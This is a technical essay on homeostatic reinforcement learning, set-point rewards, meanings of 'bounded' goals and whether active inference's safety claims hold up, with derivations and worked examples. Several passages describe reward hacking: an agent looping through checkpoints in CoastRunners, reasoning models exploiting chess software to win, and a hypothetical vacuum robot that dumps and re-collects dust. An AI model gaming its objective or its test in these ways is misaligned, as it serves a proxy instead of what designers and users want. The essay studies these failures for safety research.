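# Homeostatic reinforcement learning, bounded goals and the safety claims made for active inference

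## Why might a goal with a target be safer than a goal to maximise?

Designers of artificial agents have to express an agent's goal as a number. They can make more of some quantity always better, which makes the agent a maximiser, or they can set a target and score the agent on how close it stays. Three lines of research take the target approach: homeostatic reinforcement learning, which borrows from how animals regulate their bodies; proposals to give an AI system several bounded goals at once; and active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience. Some of their advocates argue that targets make agents safer because an agent can stop once it has enough.

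### Reward, and what goes wrong with it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner earns one point for every gram of dust it sucks up. At each moment the robot receives an observation from its sensors (a wall ahead, dirt to the left) and takes an action, and the points that follow are its reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions based on observations. Training shifts the policy towards whatever earned more points, and the total matters more than the next point. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* gives the usual formula for that total, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(t)$, where $R(t)$ is the reward at time step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to just under 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a gram of dust collected a hundred time steps from now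 counts for about 0.37 of a gram collected now.

The owner of this robot wants a clean floor. Grams of dust are only a proxy for that, and a robot that empties its bag onto the carpet and cleans up again will outscore one that cleans once and stops. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. The underlying principle is Goodhart's law, which Maier, Maier and David (2025) quote in its popular form in *Take Goodhart Seriously*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Here "target" means a number to push up, not a level to hold.) Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists test scores as a proxy for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to loop endlessly through checkpoints that gave points and never finished the race. More recently,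 reasoning models told to beat a chess engine often exploited flaws in the software around the game once they judged the opponent too strong to beat by legal play.

Maier and colleagues summarise the mathematics of why harder optimisation can make this worse. The gap between the proxy $M$ and the true goal $G$ is $\xi = M - G$. An agent that seeks out extreme values of $M$ will find cases where $G$ is high, cases where $\xi$ is high, or a mix of the two. If huge values of $\xi$ are rarer than huge values of $G$, optimising $M$ harder keeps helping. If huge values of $\xi$ are more common, they dominate what the agent finds, and $G$ stops rising and may fall. The proofs cover only particular families of probability distributions, and because nobody can write $G$ down exactly, nobody can check in advance which case applies.

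The best-known extreme example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), who imagined in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* a superintelligence whose top goal, through a mistake by well-meaning programmers, is to manufacture paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, because no number of paperclips is enough. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, point out that most known examples of reward hacking so far are benign and that designers can usually fix the objective. They worry about more competent agents. A humanoid robot running a random, untrained policy falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot maximising a random reward would rearrange the world to increase that reward. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective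 that scores only outcomes causes a catastrophe, unless the designer can supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

### Set-points

Animals instead keep internal conditions, such as body temperature and blood sugar, within a narrow range. This is called homeostasis, and the target value for each condition is its set-point. The set-point for human core temperature is near 37 °C. People shiver below it and sweat above it, and a large enough departure in either direction kills. Similarly, too little blood glucose starves the brain, and too much over several years damages nerves and blood vessels.

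Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, stresses that excess harms the very objective the agent was pursuing, apart from any side effects on other things. Much of the argument for targets depends on this point. It is a stricter condition than diminishing returns, under which a maximiser still has a reason to drink a tenth glass of water even though it is worth less than the ninth. If the tenth glass takes the agent past a set-point, drinking it makes the agent worse off. A simple way to write this is a squared loss, $(x - x^*)^2$, where $x$ is the current level and $x^*$ the set-point. The loss is zero at the set-point and grows increasingly steeply on both sides, from 1 at one unit away to 100 at ten units.

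Pihlakas concludes from this that an agent whose needs are all met can remain idle and gains little from extreme measures. A set-point should also somewhat reduce the effect of Goodhart's law, since the agent has no reason to seek extreme readings of its proxy, where the proxy is likely to differ most from the goal. A set-point doesn't help when the proxy is wrong at ordinary readings, as when a heating system holds a room at the wrong temperature because its thermometer hangs above the radiator.

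*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) recounts Harry Klopf's 1982 argument that homeostatic theories, which are built on reducing deviations from a desired operating point, were too limiting to explain intelligence. He argued that a theory of "heterostasis", with open-ended quantities to maximise, could do better. The paper also notes that the mathematical difference is small, because flipping the sign turns any minimisation into a maximisation. For example, an agent that minimises its squared distance from 37 °C is maximising minus the squared distance. Since both kinds of agent maximise something, the safety claim has to rest on the shape of the objective, specifically on there being a best level that the agent can reach. Such an objective is usually called "bounded", but people use that word for at least four different things.

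### Four meanings of "bounded"

A utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, is bounded in one sense if no outcome scores above some ceiling. Such a ceiling does not necessarily discourage excess. In a pass/fail exam, for example, marks beyond the pass mark add nothing to the result, but they aren't penalised either. A ceiling also doesn't protect against misspecification. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, the catastrophe result holds even though some outcome always has the highest proxy reward.

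A two-sided target goes further by penalising overshooting as well as falling short, which gives the agent a reason to avoid excess. Both the body's set-points and the squared loss have this form. But because the squared loss has no upper limit, even a remote chance of a large error can matter a lot. A one-in-a-million chance of being 10,000 units off counts as much as a certain error of ten units. An agent that takes such chances into account may work hard to rule them out.

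A goal with a target can cap the total reward an agent collects over time. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) studies a homeostatic reward equal, at each step, to the fall in the agent's unmet needs. Over an episode, the intermediate amounts cancel, so the total is the unmet need at the start minus the unmet need at the end. Metoyer's agents begin with three needs at 0.5 each. The squares of these sum to 0.75, which is the most that any behaviour can earn from this part of the reward. The needs grow back during the episode, but growth counts as negative reward, so relieving a regrown need only recovers what the agent had lost. Designers often treat such a cap as protection, on the assumption that gaming a signal is not worthwhile if it can provide only a fixed amount of reward. Metoyer set out to test that assumption.

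The remaining meaning concerns how the agent pursues the goal, whatever the size of the goal itself. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, describes a goal as task-like when an agent cannot keep finding better policies by using ever more effort. The entry adds that a task-like goal is not enough, because a single subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible" could still make the agent's effort open-ended. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* distinguishes two kinds of limit on pursuit. Low-impact measures restrict what else the agent changes in the world, and mild optimisation restricts how hard it searches for a better result.

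The first three properties do not guarantee the fourth. Suppose an agent is asked for exactly 100 paperclips. It has filled a bin and is 99% sure that the bin holds 100, with a 1% chance that it holds 99 because of a miscount or a theft. With better scales, a lock and a guard, the agent could cut that chance to 0.01%. The table shows the agent's expected score before and after these measures, under one version of each kind of bound. The figures are invented, and rewards are not discounted.

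| What has a bound | How the agent scores | Expected score with 1% doubt | Expected score with 0.01% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 1 if the bin holds exactly 100, otherwise 0 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| Distance from a target | Minus the squared distance from 100 | −0.01 | −0.0001 |
| Total reward | From an empty bin, 1 point for each clip closer to 100, minus 1 for each clip further away | 99.99 | 99.9999 |
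| Effort | 1 if the bin holds exactly 100, otherwise 0, less 0.05 for the extra guarding | 0.99 | 0.9499 |

In the first three rows, the agent gains from guarding its paperclips. The gains are tiny, but nothing in those objectives weighs against them, and the agent would gain again from another round of guarding. None of these objectives rewards a 101st paperclip, but each agent can still become more certain that it has a hundred, and the gains don't stop at any point short of 100% certainty. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's later book on the subject, makes the same point with a target of ten paperclips. Once the agent has apparently made them, it always gains more by checking again than by doing nothing.

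Only the penalty for effort changes the answer, and only if someone sets it well. If the penalty were 0.005 instead of 0.05, guarding would again give the higher expected score, 0.9949. The penalty also has to cover work that the agent hands to others, including copies of itself. Conversely, an agent told to make as many paperclips as it can in an hour, on one machine and with one box of wire, has an open-ended goal but very little scope.

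This arithmetic assumes an agent that computes expected scores and can find ways to raise them. A small learned policy in a simulated grid may never come across the option of hiring a guard.

### Three approaches and the question between them

Homeostatic reinforcement learning gives a learner set-points. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defined reward as the reduction of drive, a single number for how far an animal's internal quantities are from their set-points. Food is therefore worth more to a hungry animal than to one that is nearly full. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns from that reward. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes an animal that feeds to reduce its hunger as the simplest instance.

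Proposals for several bounded goals apply the same idea to AI systems in general. They give each objective a target and include a rule for balancing the objectives. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) uses small simulated worlds to test whether agents respect such goals or fail, for example by pursuing a bounded need without limit or by serving one objective at the expense of the rest.

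Active inference replaces the reward with prior preferences, a probability distribution over the outcomes the agent is built to bring about. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy, a score that combines how closely the expected outcomes match those preferences with how much information the agent expects to gain. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) presents this single objective as an advantage over reinforcement learning, where designers often add a separate component for seeking information.

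Researchers have tested whether homeostatic learners and agents with several bounded goals overconsume, balance their needs, share and tamper with their own reward. Advocates of active inference make safety claims for it, but it has no comparable record of tests. Can we infer anything about its safety from the tests of the other two approaches?

Homeostatic reinforcement learning resembles active inference, but the match is loose. Keramati and Gutkin remark that drive can be read as surprise, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability of finding an organism in a given state. On that reading, a set-point is the most probable state. Surprise is also the quantity around which active inference is built. However, *Active inference* (2019), which compares the theory with reinforcement learning, argues that matching a preferred distribution differs from maximising reward, even though one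 can treat a reward as the logarithm of a preference, or the reverse.

How far a test's results generalise also depends on whether it measured the objective itself or what an agent learned from it. The best outcome under an objective can often be worked out by hand, but a learning algorithm may never find it. Maier and colleagues call the belief that training delivers what the objective specifies the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption", and argue that it fails in practice because models have limited capacity, data are finite and the search for a good policy stops early. A capable planner, by contrast, may find the best outcome and ways of securing it that the designer never considered. An agent that overeats in a simulation may therefore have a badly written objective, or a good one that it failed to learn. Only a fault in the objective would carry over directly to an active inference agent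 with equivalent preferences, because that agent chooses its actions by a different procedure.

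## How does homeostatic reinforcement learning turn set-points into reward?

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that a bodily need, such as a shortage of food or water, creates a drive, a state of discomfort that pushes an animal to act. The animal learns to repeat whatever reduced the drive, so a pellet rewards a hungry rat because it meets a need. The theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but critics collected cases it could not explain. Animals eat and drink before they run short of anything. People work for money, which relieves no bodily need by itself. Rats quickly learn to run down an alley for a drink of milk, but not for milk that goes through a tube into the stomach.

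Set-point models of the body also couldn't explain how an animal finds food in a place it doesn't know. They could only specify a correction, such as "go and eat". Reinforcement learning algorithms can learn a long chain of actions that leads to reward, but someone has to decide what counts as reward. In 2011 Keramati and Gutkin combined the two approaches in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*. They gave Hull's drive a formula and defined reward as the fall in drive. Engineers had already tried similar ideas. In 1994 Hugues Bersini punished a simulated agent whenever its internal variables left a safe zone, and in 2006 George Konidaris and Andrew Barto calculated reward from changes in drive. Keramati and Gutkin added a general formula and a proof that connects reward to bodily stability.

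### The drive function

Suppose a body has $N$ quantities to regulate. Its internal state at time $t$ is the list $H_t = (h_{1,t}, \dots, h_{N,t})$, where $h_{1,t}$ might be blood glucose and $h_{2,t}$ water. The set-points form a second list, $H^* = (h_1^*, \dots, h_N^*)$. The drive is

$$D(H_t) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

The drive is calculated by raising the absolute gap between each quantity and its set-point to the power $n$, adding the results and taking the $m$-th root. Using the absolute gap makes the target two-sided, so an excess adds as much to the drive as an equal shortfall. When $n$ and $m$ are both 2, the drive is the straight-line distance between $H_t$ and $H^*$.

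An action has an outcome $K_t$, the list of amounts it adds to each quantity. The reward is the drive before the outcome minus the drive after it:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

If drive is measured as a straight-line distance, an animal that is 40 units short of food and 30 short of water has a drive of $\sqrt{40^2 + 30^2} = 50$. A meal of 40 units removes the hunger but leaves the thirst, so the drive falls to 30 and the reward is 20. For an animal with no thirst, the same meal lowers the drive from 40 to 0, and the reward is 40. If that animal then eats a second meal of 40 units, it ends up 40 units past its set-point, and the reward is −40.

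In this example, thirst halves the value of the meal, although the meal removes the same amount of hunger. Keramati and Gutkin intended this effect, because thirst makes animals work less for food and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

The exponents also control how quickly returns diminish. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive from a single need is the square of the gap, which is the squared loss of the previous section. If an animal is 40 units short of food and each snack provides 10 units, the first snack earns 700, the second 500, the third 300 and the fourth 100. A fifth overshoots the set-point and earns −100. With the straight-line distance and no other unmet need, each of the first four snacks earns 10. Returns for a single need diminish only if $n$ is larger than $m$, and one need suppresses another only if $m$ is larger than 1. The 2014 paper by Keramati and Gutkin states this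 condition correctly. Their 2011 paper and a later review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), print $m$ as the larger exponent, which would make the last snack before the set-point the most valuable.

### Why the rewards cancel

Write $D_t$ for the drive at time $t$, and add up the rewards over $T$ steps without discounting:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = (D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T$$

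The rewards form a telescoping sum, in which the intermediate drives cancel, as they do in Metoyer's homeostatic reward. Drive cannot fall below zero, so the total reward cannot exceed $D_0$, the drive at the start. The hungry and thirsty animal can earn at most 50, either 20 for eating and then 30 for drinking, or 10 for drinking and then 40 for eating.

The drawback of this cap is that an agent that doesn't discount has no reason to prefer a safe route to a dangerous one if both end in the same place. It could let its temperature rise by five degrees and then bring it back down, and the gain from cooling would cancel the loss from warming. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk in which height stands for drive. If every metre of descent earns a point and every metre of climbing loses one, the score depends only on where the walk starts and ends.

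Discounting breaks the tie, because a loss now counts for more than an equal gain later. The table shows four plans for the same animal, all ending at the set-points. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, low enough to make the differences visible, and needs do not grow back.

| Plan | Drive after each step | Total reward without discounting | Total reward with $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat, then drink | 30, 0 | 50 | 47 |
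| Drink, then eat | 40, 0 | 50 | 46 |
| Wait, eat, drink | 50, 30, 0 | 50 | 42.3 |
| Eat twice, exercise off the second meal, drink | 30, 50, 30, 0 | 50 | 40.1 |

The discounting agent deals with its larger need first, doesn't wait and doesn't overeat.

### The proof that seeking reward means seeking stability

The pattern in the last column holds in general. In the discounted sum, $D_1$ appears as $-D_1$ at the end of the first step and as $+\gamma D_1$ at the start of the second. Together these make $-(1-\gamma)D_1$. The same happens to every later drive, with one more factor of $\gamma$ each time. For a path that ends at the set-point, this gives

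$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\left(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots\right)$$

The bracketed term is the discounted sum of all future drives, which is Keramati and Gutkin's measure of instability. The agent cannot change $D_0$, and $1-\gamma$ is a positive constant, so the path with the highest total reward also has the lowest discounted sum of drives. For the first plan in the table, the bracketed term is 30 and the total reward is $50 - 0.1 \times 30 = 47$. If $\gamma$ is 1, then $1-\gamma$ is zero and the total reward no longer depends on instability.

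The proof in the 2014 paper compares only paths that end at the set-point. If a path stops earlier with some drive $D_T$ remaining, the total falls by a further $\gamma^T D_T$, which can change the ranking. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, object that in the original theory the body stays fixed while the agent does nothing. Such an agent has to reach its set-point only once and can then stop for good, whereas a real animal is hungry again a few hours later. They let the internal state drift continuously and define reward as the rate at which drive is falling, whatever the cause. Integration by parts then gives

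$$V = D + \ln(\gamma)\, J$$

where $V$ is the discounted total of future reward, $D$ the present drive and $J$ the discounted total of future drive. Since $\ln(\gamma)$ is negative, maximising $V$ again minimises $J$. The agent no longer has to finish at its set-point, but its internal quantities have to stay within finite limits. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) restates the result in the same form.

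"Stability" here means a low discounted sum of drive, which is a weaker condition than survival. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a drive of 100 that occurs fifty steps from now counts about as much as a drive of 0.5 now. Keramati and Gutkin therefore predict that an animal that must accept one helpful and one harmful change will take the helpful one first.

The journal eLife published the reviewers' reports on Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper, and they include several objections to this proof. One reviewer, who said he had devised the free energy principle (the theory behind active inference), found it "a little self-evident" that methods for maximising reward can regulate a body. He also argued that adjustable parameters such as $n$, $m$ and the discount factor undermine the claim to derive behaviour from a principle. Another reviewer pointed out that the definition of drive already assumes the result,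 and Keramati and Gutkin added the words "within this framework" to their claim. The criticism is fair, since the result follows from the definitions by algebra. The proof is still useful for judging safety, because it identifies exactly what an agent with this reward would do if it learned perfectly.

A third objection was to Keramati and Gutkin's argument that animals need to discount the future, because otherwise they would have no reason to avoid the detour of overheating and cooling down again. The reviewer replied that a body at 45 °C never cools down again, so the choice doesn't arise, and that uncertainty about the future is a more plausible reason for discounting. Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation. They also added a simulation of agents that start with no knowledge, 30 units from the set-point, and move one unit up or down at each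 step. One agent stayed within 40 units of the set-point for a million steps. Among 100,000 agents taking 1,500 steps each, the furthest any agent went was 61 units.

Keramati and Gutkin explain that long runs of steps in the same direction are rare and that each step away from the set-point is punished, which makes the agent less likely to repeat it. Their agents also stayed within bounds when they set $\gamma$ to 1, even though detours then make no difference to the objective, so the caution came from the learning process. It did not guarantee survival, because at least one of the 100,000 agents would have died if death lay at 50 units.

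### When the cap fails

The telescoping sum needs each step to begin at the drive where the last one ended. That fails if needs grow back between steps and nobody subtracts the growth. Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, a model of the appetite for salt, give the reward in both forms. The simpler form counts only what the animal takes in:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

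The other includes the body's natural loss of sodium, a fraction $1/\tau$ of the current level at each step:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D\left(\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\right)H_t + K_t\right)$$

In a simulation with natural sodium loss, a sodium-starved mouse learns within about 20 trials to choose salt water almost every time. After about 80 trials its sodium has passed the set-point, so salt water becomes punishing and the mouse stops choosing it. By about trial 140 its sodium has fallen below the set-point again, and it goes back to drinking salt water.

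Suppose that an animal's food deficit grows from 0 to 40 every day, and that one meal removes it. If the growth counts as negative reward, each day brings −40 and then +40, and the total never rises above the starting drive. If only the meal counts, the animal gets 40 a day, or 14,600 in a year, and the total has no limit over a longer life. This is true even though the objective still has a set-point and overeating at any one meal still reduces reward.

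An agent that earns reward only for reducing its drive can also gain by letting its needs build up. If drive is the square of the deficit and the deficit grows by 10 units an hour, an animal that eats 10 units every hour earns 100 each time, or 400 in four hours. One that waits four hours and eats 40 units at once earns 1,600, four times as much, despite being further from its set-point for most of that time. Subtracting increases in drive from the reward removes this advantage, and if future rewards are discounted, the regular eater has the higher total.

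A false estimate of what food does can also remove the cap. Digestion is slow, so Keramati and Gutkin propose that an animal calculates its reward from taste, using an estimate $\hat{K}_t$ in place of the true effect $K_t$. This explains why a rat learns nothing from milk delivered through a tube, which it never tastes, and why animals like saccharin, which tastes nourishing but has no calories. If every sip seems to supply 10 units but supplies none, a hungry animal gets reward from each sip and stays just as hungry. Keramati and Gutkin accept that their proof holds only if the estimate is unbiased, and they suggest that animals can correct it through learning. Their account of overeating adds a fixed bonus for very tasty food, which also removes the cap because the bonus doesn't cancel either.

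### Paying a penalty at every step instead

A designer could skip the subtraction and make the reward after each step minus the agent's current drive. Without discounting, the four plans in the table would then total −30, −40, −80 and −110. The accumulated penalty depends on how far the agent is from its set-point and for how long, so a detour always lowers the total reward.

With discounting, drive-reduction reward ranks paths in the same order as the penalty, because its total equals the penalty's total multiplied by $1-\gamma$, plus the starting drive, as the equation in the proof shows. The two can still differ in how easily an agent learns from them. If a hungry animal is 40 units short of food and takes a one-unit bite, it gets +1 from drive reduction and −39 from the penalty. The animal can tell from the +1 alone that the bite helped, but to learn this from the −39 it has to compare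 it with the −40 for doing nothing.

The review by Yoshida and colleagues connects this to reward shaping, a technique that adds hints to a reward without changing which policy is best. The connection takes one line of algebra:

$$D_t - D_{t+1} = (D_t - \gamma D_{t+1}) - (1-\gamma)D_{t+1}$$

The first bracket is a hint of the standard kind, and the remaining term is a small penalty at each step. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) used a simulated body with continuous motor control to compare the homeostatic rewards from earlier studies, and the difference in drive performed best.

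The two rewards also give an agent different incentives to end its own life. Suppose an agent with a drive of 50 can either end the episode immediately or walk ten steps to food that would fully satisfy it. Under the penalty, walking gives a total reward of −500 and ending the episode gives 0, so the agent does better to end it unless the designer adds a separate punishment for dying. Under drive reduction, ending the episode still gives 0, but walking gives 50, or about 17 with $\gamma$ at 0.9. Even under drive reduction, a discounting agent already at its set-point would gain a little from ending the episode, because it expects to lose slightly more reward as each need grows than it will later regain from relief.

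Psychologists have also used a simpler formula, in which the reward is the size of the outcome multiplied by the animal's hunger. Keramati and Gutkin show that this is close to drive reduction when the outcome is small, but the two diverge when it is large. If an animal is 10 units short of food, the multiplying formula gives a meal of 100 units a reward of 1,000, and doubling the meal doubles the reward. Under drive reduction with the straight-line distance, the same meal leaves the animal 90 units above its set-point, so the reward is −80. An agent trained on the multiplying formula would have a set-point only in the sense that it loses interest in food when full. While hungry, it would have no reason to refuse an enormous meal.

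### What the model explains about animals

Keramati and Gutkin built the theory to explain animal behaviour, and their model reproduces a 1969 experiment on satiety by David McFarland. He trained thirsty birds to peck a green key for water, then disconnected it and gave them a yellow key. For one group the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and for the other it delivered water through a tube to the stomach. The birds that received water by mouth pecked the yellow key increasingly often, then less and less. The other group never took up pecking it. In the model, the rise comes from learning that the key gives water, and the fall comes from the shrinking need for water. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a fixed reward for water, explains only the rise, while older set-point models explain only the fall.

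Anticipation had been particularly hard to explain with Hull's theory. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. When a cue came before each daily alcohol injection, rats learned over eight days to counteract the drop. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents learned the same response, because warming up beforehand reduces the later deviation from normal temperature.

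The 2011 paper works out how much an animal should warm itself when a cue predicts cold. If the cold will lower its temperature by $l$ degrees and $\gamma$ is just below 1, the animal does best to shiver beforehand until it is about $l/2$ degrees warmer. With the squared drive and a drop of 2 °C, an animal that waits is 0 and then 2 degrees from its set-point, for a total drive of 4. An animal that first warms up by 1 degree is 1 degree above and then 1 degree below, for a total of 2. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, every amount of shivering gives the same total reward of zero. The result also depends on the exponents. With the straight-line distance, both animals have a total of 2, and discounting then favours waiting.

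An agent with this objective may therefore leave its set-point on purpose. Yoshida and colleagues use the example of fever to show that when bodily quantities affect one another, the best long-run policy can make one of them worse for a while. Such an agent may still have reason to act even when its current needs are met.

The model also reproduces risk aversion. Keramati and Gutkin gave a simulated animal two compartments with the same average supply of energy, one steady and one variable, and it learned to prefer the steady one. Under the squared drive, an animal 20 units short of food gets a reward of 300 from a guaranteed snack of 10 units. A coin toss between nothing and 20 units gives a reward of 0 or 400, an average of only 200. With the straight-line distance and a single need, the two options give the same average reward as long as neither overshoots. A set-point alone therefore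 doesn't make an agent cautious, and a designer who wants caution has to choose the exponents with care.

Yoshida and colleagues review the theory favourably, though one of them, Gutkin, also co-wrote the original papers. They report ample evidence that nerve signals about the body's state reach the dopamine system, which signals reward, and that these dopamine signals change with hunger and thirst as the theory predicts. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the drive function to one such case, where a dose of sodium has negative value for an animal already at its set-point. Other researchers have combined the reward with deep learning and run the resulting systems on robots.

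The theory is less secure for rewards that aren't tied to an obvious bodily quantity. In 2014 Keramati and Gutkin said it did not cover social contact or novelty. The review cites later proposals that people treat financial goals as set-points, and evidence that brain circuits regulate social contact in a similar way. It describes the finding that hunger also changes how animals socialise and care for their young as a challenge.

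## What safety is claimed for active inference, and what do its equations support?

The broadest safety claim for active inference comes from *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024), a white paper by researchers at the AI company VERSES. They argue that AI research should treat intelligence as satisfying many constraints at once, rather than as pursuing one reward. Each constraint is a preference about what happens to the agent. Some preferences are precise, such as not being eaten, and others are loose, such as wanting coffee in the morning but accepting tea. They call this approach "satisficing", a term from economics for settling on an option that is good enough.

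Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, write that active inference "provides a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making". They argue that people can trace an agent's behaviour back to its goals, because the designer writes those goals explicitly into its model of the world. They also argue that the agent avoids risk, which matters in applications such as robot-assisted surgery. *Active inference*, the paper comparing the method with reinforcement learning, makes the narrower claim that prior preferences bypass the problem of badly specified rewards. Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, adds that minimising surprise makes an agent risk-averse and corrigible, meaning it accepts correction from people.

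The support for these claims is uneven. Friston and colleagues argue from theory, and Da Costa and colleagues work through an example in a small maze. The simulations in *Active inference* compare how agents explore and adapt, but none tests a badly specified goal. Wen asserts the link between surprise and corrigibility without deriving or testing it. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the only safety experiment, a simulation of a fleet of cars whose drivers were not active inference agents.

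### Expected free energy

Suppose an agent heats a room. It can't observe the room's true state $s$, only a thermometer reading $o$. Its model specifies how likely each reading is in each state and how its actions change the state. It also has prior preferences over readings, $P(o|C)$, where $C$ is what the designer has specified. The agent first infers the present state from its readings, then predicts what would follow from each sequence of actions open to it. In active inference, a policy $\pi$ usually means one of these fixed sequences. The agent gives each policy a score, the expected free energy $G(\pi)$, and lower scores are better.

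There are two common ways to write the score. The first is risk plus ambiguity:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}[Q(o|\pi)\,\|\,P(o|C)]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{E_{Q(s|\pi)}\big[H[P(o|s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

$Q$ stands for the agent's predictions. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. "Risk" is therefore a technical term here for the mismatch between what the agent predicts and what it prefers. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so ambiguity is high when the agent expects to reach states that give unreliable readings.

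The second form is information gain plus pragmatic value, both with a minus sign because the agent wants more of them:

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{E_{Q(o|\pi)}\big[D_{KL}[Q(s|o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s|\pi)]\big]}_{\text{information gain}} - \underbrace{E_{Q(o|\pi)}[\ln P(o|C)]}_{\text{pragmatic value}}$$

Information gain is how much the agent expects its beliefs about the state to change once it sees the reading. Pragmatic value is the expected logarithm of the preference, and it has the same role as expected reward.

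In one example, a policy leaves the room equally likely to end up warm or cold, the thermometer is right 90% of the time, and the agent's preference distribution assigns probability 0.9 to a "warm" reading. The risk is 0.511 and the ambiguity 0.325, for a total of 0.836. In the second form, the information gain is 0.368 and the pragmatic value is −1.204, which again gives 0.836.

In this score, only the match to preferences is bounded. Information gain has no set-point, so an agent can always gain more information wherever it is still uncertain.

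### Set-points and rewards as preferences

A designer who wants the room at a set-point $x^*$ can use a bell-shaped preference centred there, with a standard deviation $\sigma_P$ that says how much variation is acceptable. The negative logarithm of a bell curve is a squared distance:

$$-\ln P(x) = \frac{(x-x^*)^2}{2\sigma_P^2} + \text{constant}$$

This is the two-sided squared loss from the earlier sections, multiplied by a weight. For a room 2 °C from the target, the loss is 2 if $\sigma_P$ is 1 °C and 200 if $\sigma_P$ is 0.1 °C.

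If each quantity has its own bell curve, the penalties add up, which gives the drive function with $n = 2$ and $m = 1$. Thirst would then not reduce the value of a meal unless the designer linked the two preferences. The agent also adds up its score over all the future steps it plans for, so its objective is closer to a penalty at every step than to Keramati and Gutkin's drive-reduction reward.

So far the translation favours the safety claim, because a set-point carries over easily. But any reward carries over just as easily. For a reward $R(o)$, take

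$$P(o|C) = \frac{\exp(R(o))}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The logarithm of this preference is $R(o)$ minus a constant, and the constant is the same for every policy. The robot vacuum cleaner that earns a point per gram of dust becomes an agent that prefers each extra gram about 2.7 times as strongly as the last amount. It has no set-point at all. The mathematics rules out only one case. Because probabilities have to sum to one, a preference over an unlimited number of paperclips can't keep rising forever. A designer can get round this by capping the range at a billion paperclips, and the agent would then prefer a billion.

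*Active inference* defines preferences as an exponential function of utility, so it is hard to see how preferences could bypass the problem of a badly specified reward. Its example is a thermostat whose designer must decide whether to reward it for turning on the heating only in winter. A preference for 20 °C avoids that question, but so does a reward for being close to 20 °C, and neither helps if 20 °C is the wrong temperature. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), who work within the theory, write in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that specifying a preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function".

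A second answer in *Active inference* is that agents can learn their preferences from the outcomes they achieve. The designer then doesn't have to write a goal, but loses control over what it is. The paper acknowledges that an agent may settle into habits that look "reward minimising" in reinforcement learning terms.

Da Costa and colleagues prove, more generally, that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves exactly like an active inference agent with some set of predictions and preferences. They assume that the agent and environment evolve together as a random process, that a sufficiently detailed description of the environment fixes what the agent senses and does, and that the possible histories can be counted. In the proof, an agent's preferences are just the probabilities of the paths that it and its environment tend to follow.

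They present this as a strength of the theory, and it is one for describing behaviour, but it is awkward for claims about safety. If the boat-racing agent that circled through checkpoints meets the assumptions, it is an active inference agent with a preference for going in circles. A framework that also covers the agents people worry about can't make an agent safe by itself, so any safety has to come from the agent's particular preferences.

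The same goes for the claim about many constraints. Friston and colleagues describe a Bayesian form of reinforcement learning as the special case where an agent has one very precise preference, for reward, and only weak preferences about anything else, so a designer can build a single-minded active inference agent. They also use the word "satisficing" loosely, because the agent looks for the policy with the lowest score and has no threshold at which a score counts as good enough. The designer can add some tolerance, for example by giving every temperature from 18 to 22 °C the same preference.

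### The argument from risk aversion

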